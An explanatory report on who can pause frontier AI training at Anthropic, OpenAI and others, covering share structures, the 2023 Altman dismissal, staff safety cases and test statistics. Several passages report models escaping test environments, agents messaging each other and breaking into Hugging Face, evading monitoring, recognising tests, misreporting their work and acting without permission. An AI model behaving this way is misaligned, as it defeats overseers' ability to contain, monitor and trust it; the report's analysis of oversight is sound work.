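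Dario Amodei does not hold the 50.1% himself, either. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If there is no majority, the votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, has one of the seven votes. But all seven founders have a large financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings of between 241 and 245 million shares each, including some options, which comes to about $20 billion per founder at the offer price.

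The founders seem to have gained control of a board seat through the listing. Preferred shareholders used to fill one seat, but none of the five classes of stock is preferred. Shareholders now fill that seat in the general vote, which the founders control.

Employees may also have gained some power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. This presumably works through the Class E shares, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as voting on specified protections. If so, Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on whether the trust keeps its power, which is very unusual. If the trust stopped a training run, staff could help the founders remove it or refuse to. Most existing holders cannot sell most of their shares for up to 180 days after the listing,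 so a long pause during that period could make staff's shares lose value before they can sell them.

Anthropic also planned for the founders' departure. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company buys back the Class F share for nothing. The board then splits into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. So an investor angry about a pause could not replace the whole board at one annual meeting. If the Class T share is still in place after the transition, the trust keeps its majority and ordinary shareholders elect the other directors.

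Anthropic warned in its risk disclosures that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurts shareholder value in the near term, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. It also said that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to vote out directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Because of these disclosures, an investor who later sues over a costly pause will have trouble claiming not to have known about the risk.

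But by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic also warned investors that its plan depends on using AI to build better AI, that it would lose to rivals if this failed, and that it would not pace development on its own beyond admitting embedded evaluators. Directors could therefore quote the prospectus as readily to support continuing a training run as to support stopping it.

Some of the listing's effects come from securities law rather than Anthropic's design. A listed American company must report the departure of a chief executive or director within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement. A director who has lost a vote on a training run can therefore force the company to disclose the dispute by resigning over it.

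### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, don't run the company, but together they hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's board could order its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to stop a DeepMind training run. Pichai doesn't have the votes to remove the directors in response, but Page and Brin do. A pause at Google would therefore probably hold if the two founders supported it or didn't care much about it.

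The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure and oversight by a separate body, partly because they didn't think a single company should control powerful AI. It reported that Google, which was free to refuse as the parent company, had turned them down.

Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder. He has about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, which carries a Reuters report. Meta's directors could lawfully order him to halt a training run, but he could then remove them. He wouldn't need to wait for a shareholder meeting to do so, as long as his class of shares holds a majority of the votes.

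Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. A parent company can replace the board of a wholly owned subsidiary more or less at will, so xAI's own directors matter little here compared with SpaceX's. Musk also runs SpaceX, and its two classes of shares give him significant voting power, according to Deccan Chronicle.

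Directors under a controlling founder can still insist on seeing test results, put their objections in the minutes, or vote to stop a run, so that the founder has to remove them to restart it. They can also resign and force the disclosure described above. These steps might persuade a founder who cares about his reputation or about regulators to back down, but they can't stop one who is willing to accept the consequences.

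### A board orders a stop and the chief executive refuses

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are each doing a large RL run, and overnight each company's model gets out of its test environment. At both companies, most of the directors want the run stopped, but the chief executive says the engineers have fixed the problem and the run will continue.

Delaware's default rules apply to both boards. A majority of the seats is a quorum, and a majority of the directors present can pass a resolution. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing. The chief executive is a director at both companies, so he can prevent this by refusing to consent. The other directors would then have to call a meeting, and the run would continue while they arranged it.

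| Step | Votes needed at OpenAI | Votes needed at Anthropic | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the run to stop | A majority of the company's directors present | The same, which means four if all seven seats are full and everyone attends | A later majority of the same board |
| Dismiss a chief executive who refuses | The same majority | The same majority | The same board, or its replacement |
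| Replace directors who side with him | A majority of the foundation's board | The trustees, for the trust's four seats; four of the seven founders, for the other three | At OpenAI, the foundation's board; at Anthropic, the founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

At OpenAI, a worried director would probably start with the Safety and Security Committee. It had four members in late 2025, so three votes would make a majority. The undertakings explicitly let the committee halt a release but are less clear about a training run, so it might have to take that decision to the company's board. It would be faster for the head of safety to veto a reinforcement learning run, and directors could promise to protect that person's job for doing so.

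If Altman ignored a board resolution, the directors could dismiss him as chief executive and appoint someone who would carry it out. He would keep his board seat until the foundation removed him. If the company's board backed Altman, only the foundation could intervene. Its directors elect their own successors, so investors can't vote them out, and in principle a foundation board determined to stop the run would prevail. With the membership of October 2025, however, the foundation's board would consist of the same directors who had just backed Altman, plus Kolter.

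The attorneys general could sue if OpenAI broke its undertakings, for example by overriding the committee. A court can order a company to stop, but a lawsuit takes longer than most training incidents last.

At Anthropic, an attempt to stop the run would naturally start with the board's safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its two members were Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed its prospectus, and according to loops, the trust elected both. Suppose the full board then splits by who chose each director. If the trust's fourth seat is filled, the vote is four to three and the run stops. If the seat is still empty, the vote is tied at three to three and the resolution fails, even without the chief executive's casting vote. The trustees would then need to fill the seat during the emergency with someone willing to vote against Amodei on their first day.

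The trustees cannot stop the run themselves. Popular AI notes that the filing expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss Amodei. They can only choose and remove directors based on whether those directors would dismiss him.

If four directors dismissed Amodei, he would still be a director and have his vote in Founder LLC. He and three other founders could together control the general shareholder vote, but that vote doesn't cover the trust's four seats. To reinstate him, they would have to persuade one of the trust's directors or move against the trust, probably with employees' help. Either side could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide quickly who validly held office.

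The board would also need at least one senior engineer or safety lead who had access to the computers, accepted that the directors were now in charge, and would carry out the order. If most of the technical staff refused to work for the new chief executive, the directors might lose control of the company despite winning the vote.

### How far these structures bind

One good argument for these structures is that ordinary investors can't remove the people in charge of safety at either company. Neither Amodei nor stock market investors can control the trust's four seats, and its trustees have no shares that would fall in value during a pause. OpenAI's directors are told even more clearly not to consider profit at all in safety decisions. The powers can also matter without anyone using them. A chief executive who knows that four directors could dismiss him has a reason to stop a training run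 before they ask, and outsiders would see only a voluntary pause.

Anthropic can also afford to pause for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering, and $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. The cash and investments are nearly twice those commitments, which don't include salaries and other costs. Directors who are told that a two-month pause would ruin the company should ask for the figures behind that claim.

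Sceptics have the better argument about what happens inside the boardroom. Trustees and outside directors work part-time, and few of them could tell whether an engineer's fix was adequate. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its choice of directors supports his view. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell served in the first Trump White House. They may be excellent at noticing when a chief executive is misleading them, but interpreting a sabotage evaluation takes a different skill.

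KSL reports that Anthropic also uses an exemption for companies under a single controller to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. The trust can ignore the committee's suggestions, but part-time trustees looking for a new director may well start with the names the company gives them.

The long-term commitments are a more serious obstacle to a pause than next year's bills. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion in total, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it can only pay for that by selling much more AI. Directors considering an indefinite pause would be deciding whether the company could keep those promises. Nathan Calvin of Encode told the Associated Press that OpenAI's undertakings could matter a great deal if board members took them seriously, or could turn out to be words on paper.

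On balance, these structures are much better at protecting a chief executive who wants to pause from investors than at restraining one who doesn't. The protection is strong and mostly automatic, but restraint depends on several busy people learning the facts in time and being willing to fire the chief executive over them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The share structure makes that promise easier for him to keep, but it does much less to stop him or a successor from changing his mind.

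Few uses of these powers are publicly known. The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but there is no public record of it removing one over a training run or release, or of its directors outvoting Amodei on either. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but not over a particular training run or launch, and he returned within days. In late 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Both companies announced pauses in 2026, and neither has said that its board imposed one against the chief executive's wishes.

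## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

Altman's dismissal is the best evidence on what happens when an AI company's board turns against its chief executive. A board that wanted to enforce a pause over its chief executive's objections would rely on the same power to dismiss, and could lose in the same way.

### Five days in November

At the time, a nonprofit board governed everything OpenAI did. Its six members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chair and OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors who held no shares. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

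On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced both changes the next day. OpenAI (2023) said in its statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. It gave no examples.

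The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that allowing this would be inconsistent with its mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

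Murati was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and repeated that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman.

Microsoft's response did the most damage to the board's position. The company has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and supplied the computing power for its models, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left with him, as Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* recounts. On Monday, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to move to a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays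 a Bloomberg story. Field puts the count at more than 750, or about 97% of the staff. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed, four days after he had signed Altman's dismissal.

The directors gave in on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. OpenAI promised that a committee of the new board would oversee an independent review.

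### What investigators and witnesses have said since

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately given its reasons, and that the dismissal came from a loss of trust in Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

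WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer the directors' concerns. It found that they had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). That day, the new board gave Altman his seat back and added three other directors.

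The new board commissioned this review and chose what to publish, so readers may reasonably want other evidence. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supplied a lot of it by putting most of the people involved in the dismissal under oath. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and unwind the for-profit structure.

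Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. The nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors never reached the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. OpenAI's win therefore didn't clear Altman of misleading his board, because no court has weighed his denials against the testimony that he did.

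The most detailed accusations are in a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three independent directors. He opened it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He had considered this for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

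Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, a start-up investor Altman once ran, without checking it with the colleague who was supposedly her source. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

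Murati's position is harder to make sense of. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But Murati testified that she wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati never told her own team how much she had contributed to the decision.

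### Candour, safety and personal conflict

The directors dismissed Altman mainly over concerns about his candour. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report Toner's testimony that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single thing. Altman told the court that he was honest. Some of what he allegedly failed to tell the board, such as his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund, had little to do with safety.

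Others did concern safety procedures. At least four such complaints are on record:

- **The release of ChatGPT in November 2022.** Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without communicating with it. This is a complaint about keeping the board informed, and she didn't allege that OpenAI had skipped a safety test.
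- **Changes to GPT-4.** In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that it had approved one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.
- **GPT-4 in India.** The model went into use there before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led to the dismissal.
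- **A model that Altman said could skip review.** Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the same safety board, and that she believed this was untrue, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, recounts. Sutskever's memo describes what seems to be the same episode and names the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Murati's complaint is the strongest of these because she was describing, under oath, something Altman had told her. Sutskever's version adds little, because he admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. None of the four complaints shows that a model hurt anyone or that the directors wanted to withdraw one.

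WilmerHale's finding that safety didn't cause the dismissal can be true even if all four complaints are. The directors objected that they were receiving unreliable information, including about safety reviews. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) Unreliable information and safety are hard to separate for a board that may have to order a pause, because directors can't know when to stop a release if they can't find out whether a review took place.

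There was also much personal conflict. In 2022, Murati had given Altman a written list of complaints about constant panic and changing priorities, and she testified that her concerns were "completely management related". In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also raised an old dispute in which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms.

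Toner's seat on the board had also been in question. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman. This history gave Altman's supporters an easy way to dismiss the complaints about Altman's candour as office politics, particularly since the board had published no examples, though it doesn't make the complaints false.

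### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, and nobody overruled them. Investors couldn't vote them out, and the directors gave up their seats by agreement. But they couldn't decide where OpenAI's employees worked or how Microsoft used its computers.

Individual researchers could always have left for another company, but Nadella's offer let them leave together, keep Altman and Brockman as their managers, and join a company that already supplied their computing power. The offer also made signing the letter less risky. An employee who signed after 600 colleagues had done so risked very little compared with one who resigned alone, and may have worried more about being left behind. The 700 signatures therefore don't represent 700 separate judgments about Altman's honesty, and most of the people who signed had never seen the evidence.

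Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth far less if the staff had left. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that Sutskever alone held $4 billion in vested shares. He testified that he wasn't worried about losing his stake, and said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Loyalty, fear and money all favoured Altman's return, so readers can't tell from the letter how much each mattered.

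A board committed to the nonprofit's mission might in principle have let the company collapse. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want him in charge of AGI. But if everyone had quit and gone to Microsoft, they would have built the same kind of models there, still under Altman but without a nonprofit board overseeing them. This was the strongest reason for the directors to give in, and it applied even to those with no financial interest. It's unclear whether Microsoft could have absorbed 700 people, and the directors gave in before this was tested.

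### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Altman's quick return suggests that any board will struggle to remove a popular chief executive when the staff can follow him somewhere else. People commonly conclude that a nonprofit board can't restrain a chief executive, but the board's nonprofit status doesn't seem to have been the problem. Nonprofit control protected the directors from shareholders, and they lost to employees and a supplier instead. A board of ordinary investors would have faced the same letter from employees.

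Others blame the directors' poor preparation and silence, and there is a lot of evidence for this. WilmerHale and Sutskever both called the process hasty, though they had very different reasons to criticise it. The directors chose an interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati blamed the board's handling for "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*.

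However, Murati's support for Altman's return counts against this explanation. She had supplied much of the case against him and knew it better than almost anyone, but she still wanted him back because she thought the company would fall apart without him. Better evidence might have persuaded employees who knew nothing about the case, but it wouldn't have changed her reason. The directors also had a reason for secrecy. If they had consulted more widely, Altman might have found out and organised a defence before the vote.

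The two explanations lead to different predictions about a dispute over a pause. If boards can't restrain a popular chief executive, directors who order one to stop a training run will back down within days even if they publish good evidence, and most boards will learn not to try. The only pauses will be ones the chief executive accepts. If the main problem was poor preparation, the result will depend on what staff know. Directors who had interviewed the witnesses themselves, published specific reasons and found a successor willing to defend them would keep a good part of the technical staff, and the pause would hold.

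OpenAI's board probably lost so quickly and completely because it was poorly prepared, but even a careful board might have lost because staff could leave so easily. Directors should find a dispute over a pause easier to win than the one in 2023, provided they start by ordering the run to stop and leave the chief executive in place. Employees would keep their jobs and managers, and some would already want the pause, as the debates among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest. The directors would also have a reason they could explain in a sentence. If the chief executive refused and they had to dismiss him, they could at least point to an act of defiance, which is much easier to explain to 700 employees than a pattern of behaviour.

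## How technical staff make the case for stopping

Directors get most of their reasons for ordering a pause from the company's own researchers. Researchers usually can't stop a major training run themselves, but they decide what to test for and how to describe the results. Executives have few other ways of finding out what a model does.

### What researchers control

Designing tests is probably the most powerful way for technical staff to make their case, because a danger that nobody tests for won't appear in any report. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that went into limited internal use. Staff then saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. If a later model has the same problem, researchers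 should be able to point to a failed test, which is much harder to dismiss than a colleague's bad experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, shows how specific such tests can be. One checks whether the model respects warnings, and another gives it a broken search tool.

Researchers also have to work out what an odd result means, and they can get it wrong. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from critics of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised board. The team didn't understand the significance, and in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who had recognised the messages as a failure of containment would have had a strong argument for stopping in May, though the failure is easier to recognise in hindsight.

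Whoever writes a safety report can put a bad result in the opening summary or bury it in the middle. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the overview of its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, acknowledged that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. But OpenAI published the report on launch day, too late for outsiders to use it to argue for a delay. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, doesn't seem to have thought the job gave him much influence. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, The News reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought it was next to impossible to change the company's thinking from inside at the speed it was moving.

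Some senior staff can also recommend against a launch or withhold a required approval. Companies differ in their formal rules and in how separate safety staff are from the people whose schedules they would disrupt. At OpenAI, the two groups became less separate in the summer of 2026. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the safety teams now report to a vice-president for both research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Chen acknowledged in a memo that the demands on safety were rising because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had shortened.

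Researchers also have some choice over their own work. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had helped find out why the written reasoning of Astra-class models was becoming harder to monitor, as Korbak and colleagues describe in their letter. Somebody has to choose to study a problem like that before anyone can cite it as a reason to stop. Researchers can also refuse to work on a run. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that a mass threat to leave can influence a company, but there seems to be no public case of researchers at a frontier company halting a run by declining to work on it. One person probably couldn't, since a manager can give the task to someone else, but several people might if they were the only ones who understood a system.

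Finally, staff can take their concerns directly to top executives. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. OpenAI's spokesman said it took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

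Staff also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. A researcher who gets a meeting with the chief executive may therefore not be talking to someone who makes those decisions. The current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has an easier time being heard. On 22 November 2026, he called for a limit on the progress of the most powerful systems until people had reliable ways to control them. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, but Exame (2026) pointed out that it didn't commit any company to stop.

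### Who has to prove what

The executives who answered those emails assumed that testing would continue unless somebody gave them a good enough reason to stop. NASA's managers took a similar position the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched.

On 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger launched, NASA managers held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Forecasters expected freezing temperatures at the launch site. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, because the O-rings on that flight had let gas past.

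The NASA managers attacked the recommendation, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

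Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that they had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He said it was normally the other way round. No shuttle had ever launched in such cold, so nobody could prove that the joints would hold or that they would fail, and whichever side had to supply the proof was going to lose the argument.

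The engineers also presented their evidence badly. Their charts showed only flights with damaged O-rings, some of them in warm weather, so the link with temperature looked weak. The pattern became obvious when the commission added the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder ones. A researcher who objects to a release should likewise show the tests a model passed along with those it failed.

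In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had accepted a little O-ring damage on one flight after another until it seemed normal, rather than knowingly risking the lives of the seven crew members. AI companies could easily come to accept small escapes and misleading answers from their models in the same way, particularly when most of these do no harm.

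In March 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of putting the burden of proof on those urging caution, by subtly favouring release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He was criticising a company post on safety, which he thought rewrote the history of OpenAI's cautious release of an early model, GPT-2, in 2019.

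Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious security alerts has put the burden on whoever wants to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, a smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools after determining on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

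### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 would shift the burden for whole RL runs, by requiring structured safety documentation before a run continues. As 卜 describes the procedure, it works like this:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
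3. The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Any of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during the run, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every run that relied on it.

The Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. Employees can request the original records and samples from a misaligned model after a serious incident. OpenAI also wants these records stored so that nobody can alter them.

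The dissent may help staff more than the veto does. At Thiokol, the engineers had to argue against a launch that their customer plainly wanted, and their own managers then overruled them. OpenAI's guidelines assign someone to find fault, and the team can't simply ignore the result. A dissenter still needs time, access to the data and some confidence that a harsh report won't damage their career. If the same person writes a mild dissent for every run, the exercise will soon be worthless.

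OpenAI also wants the performance reviews of the senior leaders responsible for a run to reflect its safety case and any incidents. This gives the leaders a reason to be careful, but also a reason to classify an incident as minor.

The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI described them as early guidelines that it was still putting into practice and expected to change. Mowshowitz thought full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubted that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. And he would count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even when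 a safeguard blocked it. He is right about this, because otherwise a company with good containment could learn very little about what its models are trying to do.

### What 300 clean tests can prove

A safety case also has to specify how much evidence is enough, and researchers and executives can disagree about this even when they accept the same results.

Suppose a model takes 300 independent tests and fails none. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Statisticians commonly set an upper limit on *p* at the value where this chance falls to 5%, which here is about 1%. This is called the 95% upper confidence limit, and the rule of three approximates it as 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure, or 3/300 here.

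A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. That figure is the upper limit and not the best guess, but much lower rates are worrying too, and 300 tests would usually miss them:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |

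An executive might reasonably conclude from the clean result that the model is ready. The true failure rate is probably well below 1%, and the company may be able to tolerate a few thousand failures if each one means that a user gets a misleading summary and has to check it. The new model also looks like an improvement if the previous one failed three of the same 300 tests.

A researcher might see the same result and worry about the model breaking into another company. Even one break-in would be too many, and the tests can't rule out thousands. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million uses, the team would need about three million tests without a failure. Both have the math right, but they disagree about how bad a failure would be and who has the burden of proof. Researchers could avoid some of these arguments by reporting the failure rate their tests can rule out, instead of saying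 that the model passed.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If the 300 tests are ten situations, each worded in 30 slightly different ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording, the team has in effect run only ten tests. The upper limit is then about 26%. Tests also provide less evidence when engineers fix each failure and run the same ones again, because the model may have learned those tests and little else.

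The tests also have to resemble real use, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, according to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes. Running more tests doesn't help with this, since a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could pass the extra ones too.

Failures in use may not be independent either. Thousands of copies of one model can encounter the same opportunity and respond the same way, so many could fail at once.

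### GPT-6.1 Astra

Researchers at OpenAI had an easier case to make in September 2026, because GPT-6.1 Astra's test results showed problems. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, to do complex work with less human help.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes misreporting to users what it had or hadn't done. It also acted without permission more often and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. However, it was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which was an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as a choice between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,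 as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during testing. News accounts don't name them or explain how they took the matter to management. Jain explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today. Nobody said publicly who had made the final decision. GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model from the one that had got round OpenAI's internet restrictions during training the week before.

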